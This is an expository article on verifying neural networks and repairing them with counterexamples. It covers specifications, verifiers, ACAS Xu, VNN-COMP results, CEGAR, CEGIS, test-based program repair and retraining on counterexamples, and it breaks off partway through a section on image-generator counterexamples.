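# Repairing neural networks with verification counterexamples, and the uneven robustness left by training on adversarial examples

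## Specifications, verifiers and counterexamples for neural networks

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove claims about trained neural networks. One such claim might be that a collision-avoidance network never clears an aircraft to continue towards another, or that faint noise on a photograph never changes the label an image classifier assigns to it. When a claim is false, a verification program can return an input that violates it, called a counterexample. Neural network repair is the task of then changing the network to remove the fault.

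Programmers have long used counterexamples to correct ordinary software, where they can usually trace a failing input to a line of code. A neural network's behaviour depends instead on thousands or millions of numbers that a training procedure adjusted until the network did well on a finite set of examples. Each number can affect the output on many inputs, so a counterexample proves that the network is wrong but reveals little about what to change.

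### Networks and specifications

A feed-forward network computes its output in layers, and each layer reads only the one before it. A layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix $W$ of weights, adds a vector $b$ of biases, and then (except in the last layer) applies an activation function $\sigma$ to every entry. The most common activation in verification research is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is $\max(0, z)$: positive numbers pass through and negative ones become zero. With $L$ hidden layers the whole network is the function

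$$\mathrm{net}_\theta(x) = W_{L+1}\,\sigma(\dots \sigma(W_1 x + b_1) \dots) + b_{L+1},$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and biases together. A classifier has one output per class, and its label is the class with the largest output. Since every ReLU either passes its input or returns zero, the network is piecewise linear. The input space falls into a large number of flat-sided pieces, and on each piece the network is a plain linear function plus a constant.

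A specification consists of a set $X$ of inputs and a set $Y$ of outputs that are allowed on all of them. The network satisfies it if $\mathrm{net}_\theta(x)$ lies in $Y$ for every $x$ in $X$, and a counterexample is any $x$ in $X$ for which it does not. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, add a satisfaction function $f$, which turns an output into a single number that is zero or more exactly when the output is allowed. A negative value measures the violation. Verification then becomes a minimisation problem,

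$$f^* = \min_{x \in X} f(\mathrm{net}_\theta(x)),$$

and the network satisfies the specification if and only if $f^* \ge 0$. If the minimum is negative, an input that attains it is a most-violating counterexample. Many different functions $f$ can describe the same set $Y$, so which counterexample counts as the worst depends partly on how the engineer chose to measure.

Local robustness is the specification that researchers study most. For an image $x_0$ whose correct class is $c$, the input set contains every image whose pixel values each differ from those of $x_0$ by at most $\epsilon$. This set is a ball in the $L_\infty$ norm, which has the shape of a box. The allowed outputs are those in which class $c$ scores highest, and a natural satisfaction function is the score of $c$ minus the highest score of any other class. A counterexample to local robustness is an adversarial example. For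 the small colour images of the CIFAR-10 collection, which have 3,072 pixel values each, a common choice is $\epsilon = 8/255$, or eight steps of brightness out of 255. Even if pixels could take only whole steps, the box would hold up to $17^{3072}$ images, a number with almost 3,800 digits, which is far too many to test one by one. Local robustness also covers only the surroundings of one known image, so a network can satisfy it at one image and violate it at another.

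The other standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that originally used a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. Engineers built a prototype that replaces the table with 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time left until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, and the two speeds. It scores five advisories (clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) lists ten properties that these networks should have.

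Property 3 concerns an intruder straight ahead and approaching. Its input set is the box where the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, the direction is within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, the relative heading is at least 3.10 radians (almost exactly opposite), and the two speeds are at least 980 and 960 feet per second. Aircraft in that position would meet in under a second. The property requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score, so the satisfaction function can be the score of "clear of conflict" minus the lowest of the other four scores. The property applies to 42 of the 45 networks. The other three cover cases where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft are still a minute or more from sharing an altitude.

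Katz and colleagues proved property 3 for all 42 networks. Property 8 requires that, with a large vertical separation and a previous advisory of "weak left", the network either repeats that advisory or reports no conflict. Their program found an input on which the network did neither. The developers had seen the same discrepancy in simulation and planned to remove it by retraining. Property 2 failed on 35 networks, but the engineers decided that the behaviour was acceptable. A counterexample shows that a network and its specification conflict, and sometimes the specification needs correcting instead of the network.

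### How verifiers and falsifiers search

Boetius and colleagues use the word "verifier" only for a search procedure that finds a counterexample whenever one exists. If a verifier finishes without finding any, this proves that the network satisfies the specification. A falsifier also returns only genuine counterexamples, but it may miss some, so the network may violate the specification even if a falsifier finds none.

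An adversarial attack is a falsifier for local robustness. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual attack, starts at a point in the box around an image, finds the direction in which the network's error grows fastest, takes a small step that way, moves the point back into the box if it has left, and repeats. PGD takes little compute and scales to very large networks, but like any local search, it can get stuck in a local optimum.

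Verifiers rely on each ReLU having only two states. With the state of every ReLU fixed, the network is linear, and a linear programming solver can quickly decide whether any input that produces this pattern of states is a counterexample. But an ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, and so $2^{300}$ patterns. Verification methods differ in how they avoid checking every pattern.

Reluplex is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a type of solver that combines logical case distinctions with arithmetic. It extends the simplex algorithm for linear programs. During the search, it lets the input and output of a ReLU temporarily violate the ReLU function, then corrects them. It splits the problem into a ReLU's two states only after correcting that ReLU five times. After splits on about a tenth of the ReLUs, the bounds derived during the search often determined the states of all the others.

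Mixed-integer programming hands the case distinctions to a general optimisation solver. For a ReLU with input $z$ and output $v$, the encoding adds a variable $s$ that must be 0 or 1, a very large constant $M$, and the constraints

$$0 \le v \le Ms, \qquad z \le Ms, \qquad |z - v| \le M(1 - s).$$

With $s = 1$ they force $v = z$, and with $s = 0$ they force $v = 0$ and $z \le 0$.

The strongest current tools use branch and bound. They first bound each neuron's output over the whole input set, using a method that is quick to compute but can give loose bounds. Suppose a network has one input $x$ between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and their sum as its output, and the specification requires the output never to exceed 1. Each hidden neuron lies between 0 and 1, so the bound on the sum is 2, and the proof fails. No input makes both neurons equal 1 at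 once, so this violation is a spurious counterexample caused by the loose bound. The tool therefore branches on whether the first neuron is active. If it is, $x$ is at least 0, so the second neuron is zero and the output is at most 1. The other branch works the same way, which completes the proof. In a larger network the tool keeps splitting, either on the states of ReLUs or on the input box, until it has proved every branch, found a real counterexample or run out of time.

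### Why exact verification is hard

No cleverness in the splitting will make verification fast on every network, unless a central conjecture of computer science is false. Katz and colleagues showed this by translating logic puzzles into networks. The puzzle, known as 3-SAT, asks whether true-or-false values exist that satisfy a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". Let inputs of 0 and 1 stand for false and true. For a clause whose three parts have the values $q_1, q_2, q_3$, a small piece of network computes

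$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3),$$

which is 1 if at least one part is true and 0 otherwise. A final neuron adds up the clauses. Now take the specification that this sum always stays below the number of clauses. A counterexample to it is a solution of the puzzle. (A further piece of network keeps the inputs close to 0 or 1.) Finding counterexamples is therefore at least as hard as 3-SAT, which is NP-hard, and Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, proved that it stays NP-hard for networks with a single layer and simple specifications.

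Finding a counterexample is also in NP, because a proposed counterexample is easy to check. The original proof used the input as the certificate. Sälzer and Lange objected that real numbers cannot be guessed effectively without a bound on the length of their representation, and the expanded version of their paper, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), supplies one. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) gives a short proof by guessing the state of every ReLU and the constraint that is violated, then solving a linear program. Finding a counterexample is thus NP-complete, and verification, which means deciding whether no counterexample exists, is co-NP-complete. Repair, where the weights are also unknown, appears to belong to a higher complexity class.

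These statements cover only the worst case, not how hard it is to verify the networks people actually train. The evidence on that comes from competitions.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP, runs every tool on hardware of equal cost with a time limit for each problem. The 2025 edition, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe, had eight teams and 16 benchmarks in its regular track. In 2026 there were thirteen tools and 24 regular benchmarks, with 3,373 problems, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, is a branch-and-bound tool that computes its bounds on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of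 the problems, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. Its results on six of the benchmarks give an idea of the range:

| Network | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13 thousand | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifier (safeNLP) | 4 thousand | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers (ResNet) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
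| TinyImageNet classifier (ResNet) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68–76 thousand | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Verifying the ACAS Xu networks is now routine. In 2017, Reluplex needed almost eight hours to check property 3 on 42 networks, and it timed out on four networks for property 1. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

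A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The VGG-16 network has nearly two thousand times as many parameters as the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved all of its problems, some of which allow changes to only a single pixel. Verification time depends on how many neurons' states the bounds leave undetermined. The Relusplitter benchmark deliberately makes problems harder by rewriting a network into an equivalent one with more of these neurons. The transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs.

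The percentages for several image benchmarks understate how well the tools do on ordinary images, because the organisers removed the easy cases beforehand. In a less filtered test, α,β-CROWN was given 60,000 local-robustness questions about six image classifiers trained to be provably robust, and it left 2,994 (5%) undecided after 1,000 seconds each. It failed to decide 22 of the 60 questions in a competition set weighted towards the slow ones.

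Verification tools also make mistakes. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but the designers of that benchmark had excluded most cases with known counterexamples, so a false proof there could easily go unnoticed. A claimed counterexample is much easier to check, since the organisers only have to run the network on it. Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that its designers hid from gradient attacks. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses PGD to find violations, found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45. On the sentence classifier, SuperSimple found all 662 counterexamples. A failed attack is decent evidence that an ordinary network has no counterexample, but the evidence is weak if the network has been made hard to attack, whether deliberately or by its training procedure.

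In the regular track, the tools do not verify any language models. The sentence classifier comes closest, but there a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the tools verify only the small network that takes this list as input.

### Two ways to train on adversarial examples

The simplest use of a counterexample is to train on it. In adversarial augmentation, an engineer attacks a finished network, collects the adversarial examples in a finite set $A$, gives each its correct label, and trains again on the original data $D$ together with $A$:

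$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,c) \in D \cup A} \ell(\mathrm{net}_\theta(x), c),$$

where the loss $\ell$ measures how badly the output fits the correct class $c$. Adversarial training replaces the fixed set with a search inside the objective. Its standard form is the min-max problem that Madry and colleagues set out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017):

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,c) \sim \mathcal{D}} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \ell(\mathrm{net}_\theta(x + \delta), c).$$

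Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the data distribution and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over it. The inner maximization searches for the worst change $\delta$ to each image, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to withstand it.

The examples in $A$ are failures of the old network, and they stay fixed as the weights change. The network can learn all of them while new adversarial examples appear nearby, and the augmented loss does not measure these new failures. Adversarial training instead repeats the inner search at each step against the current weights. Counterexample-guided repair is intermediate, since it adds new counterexamples each round and keeps the old ones. Adversarial training still gives no guarantee. Computing the inner maximum exactly is about as hard as verification, so in practice a few steps of PGD approximate it, and the network trains only on the points the attack finds.

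In *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) listed using counterexamples to improve neural networks as a future challenge. Counterexamples already guide model refinement and automatic program repair in software and hardware. They thought it reasonable to expect the same for neural networks, since tools can already find adversarial examples, but considered it relatively unclear how to use those examples to make a network more correct, other than by adding them to the training data. They warned that doing so "may lead to bias towards those input subspaces with adversarial examples", but did not test this. Such bias could mean that robustness improves only near the adversarial examples the attack found, or that the extra weight on those regions makes the network worse elsewhere. Testing these two possibilities requires different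 experiments.

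## How counterexamples guide refinement, synthesis and repair of software

The model refinement and program repair that Huang and colleagues had in mind are both loops in which a tool finds a counterexample, changes something in response, and checks again. The change depends on the method. Abstraction refinement changes a simplified model of the program, not the program itself. Synthesis adds the counterexample to a list of inputs that the next candidate program must handle correctly. Automatic program repair edits an existing program, using failing tests to decide where to edit and which edits to reject.

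### Refining a model of the program

Model checking verifies a piece of hardware or software by exploring every state it can reach. A state records the value of every variable, so the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. A design with 500 one-bit registers can have $2^{500}$ states. Engineers therefore check an abstraction, a smaller model that treats groups of states as one. They used to build these models mostly by hand. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues automated the work in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000), with a method now usually called CEGAR.

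The smaller model must keep every behaviour of the real system, so it has a transition from one group to another whenever at least one state in the first group leads to a state in the second. If a property holds on every run of the model, it therefore holds on every run of the system. The model may also allow runs that the system does not, so a run of the model that violates the property may be real or spurious.

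Clarke and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. The property to check is that the light always turns red again. Suppose the abstraction merges green and yellow into a single state, "go". Since green leads to yellow, the model has a transition from "go" to itself, which allows the light to stay on "go" forever. The real light cannot do this, so the counterexample is spurious. Splitting "go" back into green and yellow removes it.

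The tool recognises a spurious run automatically by replaying it on the real system. In another example from the paper, a program has twelve states, the abstraction groups them as 1–3, 4–6, 7–9 and 10–12, and the model checker returns a run through all four groups. The tool computes which states the program can reach at each step. In the third group, the program can reach only state 9, which has no transition to the fourth group. The model includes the last step because state 7 has such a transition, but the program never reaches state 7. The tool then splits the third group to separate states 7 and 9, which removes the spurious run.

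There are usually several ways to make the split. Finding the one that adds the fewest new groups is NP-hard, so the tool uses a faster method that may add more than necessary. The loop always ends, because each refinement splits a group and a finite system has only finitely many states. In the worst case, the model grows as large as the system itself, so checking it is no easier than checking the system directly.

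In practice the tool often finishes much earlier. Two existing model checkers failed to verify a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 500 registers, but the new tool found a previously unnoticed bug in it after three refinements. On five smaller designs, the tool was between about 1.2 and 4.3 times as fast as an existing model checker. CEGAR ends with either a proof or a genuine counterexample, so an engineer still has to correct any bug it finds.

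### The same loop on neural networks

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, applied CEGAR to networks. They replace a network $N$ with a smaller network $\bar N$ whose output is at least as high on every input:

$$\bar N(x) \ge N(x) \quad \text{for all } x.$$

If the specification requires the output to stay at or below a limit $c$, a proof for $\bar N$ also covers $N$. Many other specifications can be put in this form by adding a few neurons. Suppose that on some input the original network $N$ returns 3 and the smaller network $\bar N$ returns 5. Both outputs are within a limit of 10, but if the limit is 4, only the smaller network violates the specification, so the counterexample is spurious.

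The tool builds the smaller network by merging neurons. It first rewrites $N$ as an equivalent network with up to four times as many hidden neurons. In the rewritten network, increasing a neuron's value either always raises the final output or always lowers it, and all of the neuron's outgoing weights have the same sign. Two neurons in the same layer can merge if they have the same effect on the output and their outgoing weights have the same sign. If increasing their values raises the output, the merged neuron takes the larger of their two weights on each incoming connection, and its outgoing weights are the sums of theirs. Its value is then at least as high as that of either original neuron, so the output cannot fall.

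The tool uses a spurious counterexample to choose which merger to undo. In an example from Elboher and colleagues, three neurons read two inputs with the weights (1, −2), (4, −1) and (2, −3), and the merged neuron has the weights (4, −1). On the input (1, 0), the three original neurons have the values 1, 4 and 2. The merged neuron replaces all of them with the value 4, which makes the output too high. For each incoming weight of each original neuron, the tool multiplies the difference from the merged neuron's weight by the difference between the two neurons' values. Each neuron's largest product is 3 × 3 = 9 for the first, 0 for the second, and 2 × 2 = 4 for the third. The tool therefore separates the first neuron and leaves the other two merged.

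After enough splits, $\bar N$ becomes equivalent to $N$, so the loop terminates as long as the underlying verifier does. The loop does not change the weights of $N$, so any faults in $N$ remain. The spurious counterexamples only improve the proof attempt. The algorithm in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) likewise returns either a proof about the original network or a counterexample, and never a corrected network.

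The loop may not save time. Elboher and colleagues added it to the verifier Marabou and gave each problem up to 20 hours. On 90 problems about the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, adding the loop raised the number solved from 35 to 58. On 900 local-robustness problems for the same networks, the number solved fell from 893 to 805, but the median time on problems that both versions solved dropped from 15 seconds to 0.026 seconds.

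In *Abstraction and Refinement*, Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022) attributed much of the older method's trouble to its fourfold rewriting of the network. In their tests on the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 hidden neurons, the abstract networks on which the older method succeeded averaged between 684 and 887. Their tool, NARv, at most doubles the network before merging neurons, and it can also replace a neuron with a constant. Its abstract networks averaged between 210 and 271 hidden neurons. On an image classifier with 600 hidden neurons and a limit of ten hours per problem, Marabou alone solved 16 of 48 robustness problems, and Marabou with NARv solved 34.

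Abstraction can also simplify the activation functions while keeping all the neurons. Pulina and Tacchella, who developed the repair tool NeVer, tried this in 2010 on networks with a few dozen neurons. Demarchi and Guidotti (2022), in *Counter-Example Guided Abstract Refinement for Verification of Neural Networks*, replace each ReLU with a looser triangular region and restore the exact function where a spurious counterexample suggests it matters. Their abstraction gives only a violating output, so the tool must first search for an input that comes close to producing it. The loop did not outperform their earlier algorithm. Branch and bound also refines loose bounds, but it can choose where to split without using a counterexample.

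### Building a program from counterexamples

A counterexample can also help to write a program that does not exist yet. In sketching, a programmer writes a program with gaps in it, together with a slower but simpler program that serves as the specification. A tool then fills the gaps with constants so that both programs give the same output on every input. Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues (2006), in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, write the problem as

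$$\exists c \;\; \forall x : \; P(x) = S(x, c),$$

where $P$ is the specification, $S$ is the sketch, $x$ is an input and $c$ stands for the missing constants. The formula is hard to solve directly because it asks for one choice of $c$ that works for all $x$. Their tool alternates between two easier problems, a method that Solar-Lezama (2012), in *Program sketching*, calls counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS:

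1. Find constants that give the right output on a short list of inputs, which at first holds a single random input. If there are none, the sketch cannot work.
2. Search all inputs for one on which the completed program is wrong. If there is none, the program is finished.
3. Add that input to the list and return to step 1.

One of the paper's examples is a function that finds the rightmost 0 in a binary word and returns a word with a single 1 in that position. For 0111 the result is 1000. A programmer may suspect that some fast formula exists without remembering the details, and write the sketch

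$$\text{not}(x + a) \;\text{and}\; (x + b),$$

where "not" flips every bit, "and" compares two words bit by bit, and $a$ and $b$ are the gaps. For words of four bits there are 256 possible pairs of constants.

Suppose the first input is 0000, for which the right output is 0001. This leaves 27 pairs, and the tool might try $a = 2$, $b = 1$. The check finds that this pair fails on 0001, and only 9 pairs are right on both inputs. If the tool next tries $a = 4$, $b = 1$, the check finds an error on 0011, which leaves 3 pairs. If it then tries $a = 8$, $b = 1$, the check finds an error on 0111, which leaves only $a = 0$, $b = 1$. This pair passes the final check, so four inputs were enough to determine a program that is correct on all sixteen.

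Each counterexample here becomes a constraint on all later candidates. It eliminates the program that failed and every other program that fails on the same input, so no input can appear as a counterexample twice. An input of $m$ bits has at most $2^m$ values, so the loop must end. (This argument does not cover infinite input domains, such as the real numbers.)

The bound of $2^m$ is far too large to be useful by itself, but in experiments the number of synthesis rounds grew roughly in line with the number of unknown bits, not the number of possible inputs. The largest test was one round of the AES encryption standard, with lookup tables containing 32,768 unknown bits. Its 128-bit input block alone has $2^{128}$ possible values, but the tool finished after 655 synthesis rounds, in a little over an hour. The resulting cipher ran less than 10% slower than a hand-optimised OpenSSL version.

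CEGIS gives a guarantee because of the check in step 2. Constants that fit the finite list of inputs could easily be wrong on others, so the tool searches all the other inputs before accepting the constants.

### Repairing a program with failing tests

Most software has no complete specification, but it usually has a test suite, which lists some inputs with their correct outputs. A common approach to automatic repair, called generate-and-validate, starts with a program that fails at least one test. The tool ranks the program's statements by how likely they are to have caused the failure, tries many small edits to the top-ranked ones, and accepts an edit if the program then passes every test.

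Take a function that decides whether a bank customer may withdraw money:

```
withdraw(balance, amount):
    if amount >= balance: return "refused"
    return "paid"
```

The withdrawal check should use `>` instead of `>=`, because a customer may empty the account. A test that withdraws 30 from a balance of 100 passes, but one that withdraws 100 from the same balance fails. Only the failing test reaches the instruction that returns "refused", so the fault appears to be there. If the repair tool deletes that instruction, both tests pass and the tool can accept the patch, even though customers can now withdraw any amount.

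Researchers call this problem "patch overfitting", where a patch passes the tests but is wrong on other inputs. A test that withdraws 150 from a balance of 100 would have exposed the error. The deletion is also easier to find than the right edit, because the tool does not have to work out the correct condition.

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined how often this happens. GenProg, a repair tool that searches for patches with a genetic algorithm, had reportedly fixed 55 of 105 defects in real programs. Qi and colleagues applied its 414 published patches and reran the tests while comparing the actual outputs. They then analysed the patches that passed.

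| Outcome for GenProg's patches | Number |
|---|---|
| Published patches | 414 |
| Gave the right output on every test | 110 |
| Of these, equivalent to a single deletion (or an early exit) | 104 |
| Correct | 5 |

The five correct patches fixed two of the 105 defects. Most of the 414 patches gave wrong output even on the tests meant to check them, and this often went undetected because a test script checked only whether the program exited without an error code. Better scripts can remove this fault in the experiment. Another 105 patches gave the right output on every test but were still wrong. Several removed a safety check because one test triggered it by mistake and no test needed it to work. One such patch, in the image library libtiff, reintroduced a security hole that could let a remote attacker run code.

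Qi and colleagues judged correctness themselves, but they supported their judgement with a new test exposing the fault in each incorrect GenProg patch. They also found that 36 of the 105 "defects" were deliberate changes of functionality, not bugs, which makes the benchmark an odd one for testing repair tools. Two other tools, RSRepair and AE, did about as badly as GenProg, correctly patching two and three defects respectively. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, and it correctly fixed three defects, as many as AE and one more than GenProg. These results concern early search-based tools and do not measure what later ones can do.

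Counterexamples can rule out bad repairs, but a repair tool also needs some way to produce a good one. When Qi and colleagues added the new tests and reran GenProg on the defects it had patched incorrectly, it found 13 new patches for two of the defects, all of them wrong. After they added tests against those patches, it found none. This may be partly because GenProg can make only certain edits. Another project searched a richer set of edits that contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and GenProg could have made only three of those patches.

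Adversarial augmentation has the same weakness as repair with a test suite, because it uses only a finite list of known failures. Alternating between retraining and verification is closer to CEGIS, since the verifier checks all the inputs covered by the specification before the loop stops.

### What these loops need and networks lack

A tool can also record the value of every neuron when a network fails on an input, which gives something like a trace, but it is difficult to find the fault in it. In the withdrawal function, the failing test ran an instruction that the passing test skipped. A fully connected network has no such branches. Every input passes through every layer, and although some ReLUs return zero, the output typically depends on a large share of the weights. No single weight has a meaning that an engineer could check against the intended behaviour. Elboher and colleagues note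 that code reviews and coding guidelines, which make handwritten software more reliable, have yet to be applied successfully to networks.

CEGAR can identify individual neurons to split because the original network provides the right value for every neuron in the smaller one. When the original network is itself wrong, nothing provides those values. The specification restricts the outputs but does not determine what value any hidden neuron should have had.

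It is also harder to limit which inputs an edit to a network affects. Changing the message in the "refused" branch affects only withdrawals that reach that branch. Suppose instead that the small network from the previous section, whose output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, must output no more than 0.8 at $x = 0.9$. Reducing the first neuron's outgoing weight from 1 to 0.8 lowers the output there from 0.9 to 0.72, but it also lowers the output by a fifth at every other positive $x$. Deleting one line of ordinary code can also break behavior unrelated to the failing test, as the libtiff patch shows, so the difference is one of degree. But a programmer can often tell from the code which runs will reach a line, while finding out which inputs a change to one weight in a large network will affect is a verification problem of its own.

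CEGIS also depends on a solver that either finds constants satisfying all the counterexamples so far or proves that none exist. In training, gradient descent may fail to find suitable weights even if they exist, so its failure does not show that there are none. A sketch also leaves few candidates open, so in the four-bit example each new input removed at least two thirds of those that remained. A network with thousands or millions of weights can usually fit the same counterexamples with a great many different weight settings, which can give very different outputs on other inputs.

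Finally, the AES specification determined the right output for every input. People mostly train networks for tasks where nobody can write such a specification, and the properties they write down cover only part of the behaviour they want. A repaired network can satisfy all of those properties and have lost something useful, just as the patched withdrawal function passed its tests even though it could no longer refuse a withdrawal.

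## Retraining a network on its counterexamples

The simplest way to apply the CEGIS loop to a network is to replace the search for constants with training. An engineer

1. runs a verifier or falsifier on the network,
2. collects some of the counterexamples it returns,
3. decides what the network should have output on each of them,
4. trains the network again with these corrections, and
5. goes back to step 1, stopping when the tool finds no more counterexamples.

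In program sketching, step 3 needs no decision because the specification is itself a program that computes the right output. For neural networks, step 3 is often the hardest.

### Finding counterexamples and checking again

A loop may stop too early if it relies on a falsifier or if its verifier has a bug. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) notes that researchers have found errors in several verifiers, and it generates test problems whose correct answers are mathematically proven. The opposite mistake is to treat a spurious counterexample as real and change the network where it was already right. *Hyperlyve* (2026), an exact verifier for networks that certify the stability of a control system, avoids corrupting the training data in this way. A spurious counterexample with a correct label does no such damage, since it is just another data point.

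Many verifiers stop at the first counterexample, which reveals only one of the ways the network fails. Wei, Jia and colleagues (2023) add in *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros* that some counterexamples are outliers, so the retraining loop may need several rounds to find where a faulty region ends. Their system, Ouroboros, collects counterexamples from different parts of the input space and samples more points around them. Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021) found in *SpecRepair* that repairs succeeded more often with the most-violating counterexample than with the first violation found, though they give no figures for this.

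Retraining can change the output anywhere, so the old proofs no longer hold and the verifier must start again. Ouroboros first tests the new network on old counterexamples, and skips the slow verification step if the network still fails on them. Retraining also takes time. According to *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026), the existing tool FOSSIL often needs many rounds, each with up to 1,000 passes through the training data. Ladner and colleagues describe verification as the growing bottleneck for image classifiers trained to be provably robust. Training on counterexamples does not necessarily make a network easy to verify. On a quadrotor problem, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) reports that certified training, which uses computed bounds, produced a network five times faster to verify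 than one trained on counterexamples.

### What the network should have output

A local robustness specification gives every image in the box the label of the image at its centre. Some of these labels may be wrong. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) argues that changing an image can change how likely each label is to be correct, so copying the original label introduces errors into the training data.

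A safety rule usually forbids some outputs without specifying which of the others is correct. Suppose a collision-avoidance network must not give "clear of conflict" the lowest score, but on some input it scores that advisory 1, "weak left" 3, and the other turns 4, 5 and 6. The closest allowed output gives "clear of conflict" and "weak left" a score of 2 each and leaves the other scores unchanged. A tiny further change then gives "weak left" the lowest score, which makes it the chosen advisory. Correcting the output this way always promotes the network's second choice. If the aircraft should have made a strong right turn, the new label satisfies the specification but is still wrong.

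Another option is to add a penalty to the loss, which doesn't require a label. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a network must output less than 10 whenever its input is below 10, but it outputs 20 on the input 5. The correct output is unknown, but the penalty $\max(0, \mathrm{net}_\theta(5) - 10)$ still pushes the output down until it reaches 10.

In regression, where the network predicts a quantity, a limit on the output does little to narrow down the true value. Sometimes the application can supply that value. A database index, for example, predicts where a key is stored in a sorted table, and the database can look up the right position, even for a key that is missing. Otherwise an engineer needs a measurement or a simulator. This includes the applications where networks are most useful, in which nobody knows the function the network is meant to approximate.

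### A robot arm with 141 training points

Pulina and Tacchella (2010), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, had a simulator but also tested what happens without one. Their network predicts one coordinate of a robot hand's position from the angles of the arm's six joints. The training set held 141 simulated positions, all between −0.35 and 0.35 metres, so they considered any prediction outside that range unsafe. The network had only three hidden neurons, and its typical error on points left out of training was 0.024 metres, which would normally count as very satisfactory.

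The tool NeVer replaces each neuron's smooth activation function with a chain of boxes that contain it, and shrinks the boxes after a spurious counterexample. It proved that the network's output always stays within ±0.575 metres, but found a genuine violation of the tighter ±0.550 bound.

While proving the ±0.575 bound, NeVer found a spurious counterexample, a set of joint angles for which the real network predicted 0.484 metres and the simulator gave 0.17. The prediction was within ±0.575 but outside the intended range of ±0.35, so the point was a real counterexample for that range, which may help to explain why it was so useful.

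Pulina and Tacchella added this one point to the data, with the simulator's answer as its label, and trained a new network. For comparison, they trained ten networks with one random point each, also labelled by the simulator. They then repeated the experiment with a second spurious counterexample, keeping the first in every training set. The ten comparison networks each received a random point in place of the second counterexample.

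| Point added | Proven bound, first round | Proven bound, second round |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious counterexample | ±0.400 m | ±0.355 m |
| Random point (ten networks) | ±0.47 to ±0.60 m | ±0.40 to ±0.56 m |

Two well-chosen points therefore brought the bound almost to the intended range. The comparison used only one network per counterexample, so part of the difference may be due to chance in training. Pulina and Tacchella had no theoretical explanation for it.

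They also warned that after retraining with a single extra point, NeVer can fail to prove a bound it could prove before. In the second round, for example, the proven bound was ±0.400 with the first counterexample alone, but adding a correctly labelled random point widened it to as much as ±0.56.

The automated version of NeVer needs no simulator because it labels each spurious counterexample with the network's own output. It then retrains the network and makes the boxes smaller. This procedure proved a bound of ±0.450 in three rounds and 3.1 seconds. Surprisingly, the retraining helps even though the labels only repeat what the network already does. One possible reason is that the real network stays within the bound at every spurious counterexample, so the new data contain no violations. If the tool finds a genuine counterexample, it stops and reports that the network is unsafe, as it did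 for a bound of ±0.425.

Pulina and Tacchella also tried retraining without making the boxes smaller. NeVer then needed 36 rounds and 59 seconds to prove the same ±0.450, and the added points equalled about a quarter of the original data. They saw a high risk of overfitting, where a network fits its training points closely but predicts badly on others. They did not report the prediction error of any repaired network, so the tighter bounds may have come with lower accuracy.

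### Counterexamples from an image generator

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, avoided the labelling problem by generating their own images. Their program pastes one to three cars onto a road scene and varies the cars' positions and the picture's brightness, contrast, sharpness and colour. Because the program places the cars, every picture comes with the correct label.

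They trained squeezeDet, a network that detects cars, on 1,500 of these pictures. On 750 others, its precision (the share of its detections that are correct) and recall (the share of cars it finds) were both about 98%. They defined a counterexample as a picture on which either figure is below 75%, and searched for them by sampling. They then added 750 counterexamples to the training set and kept others for testing.

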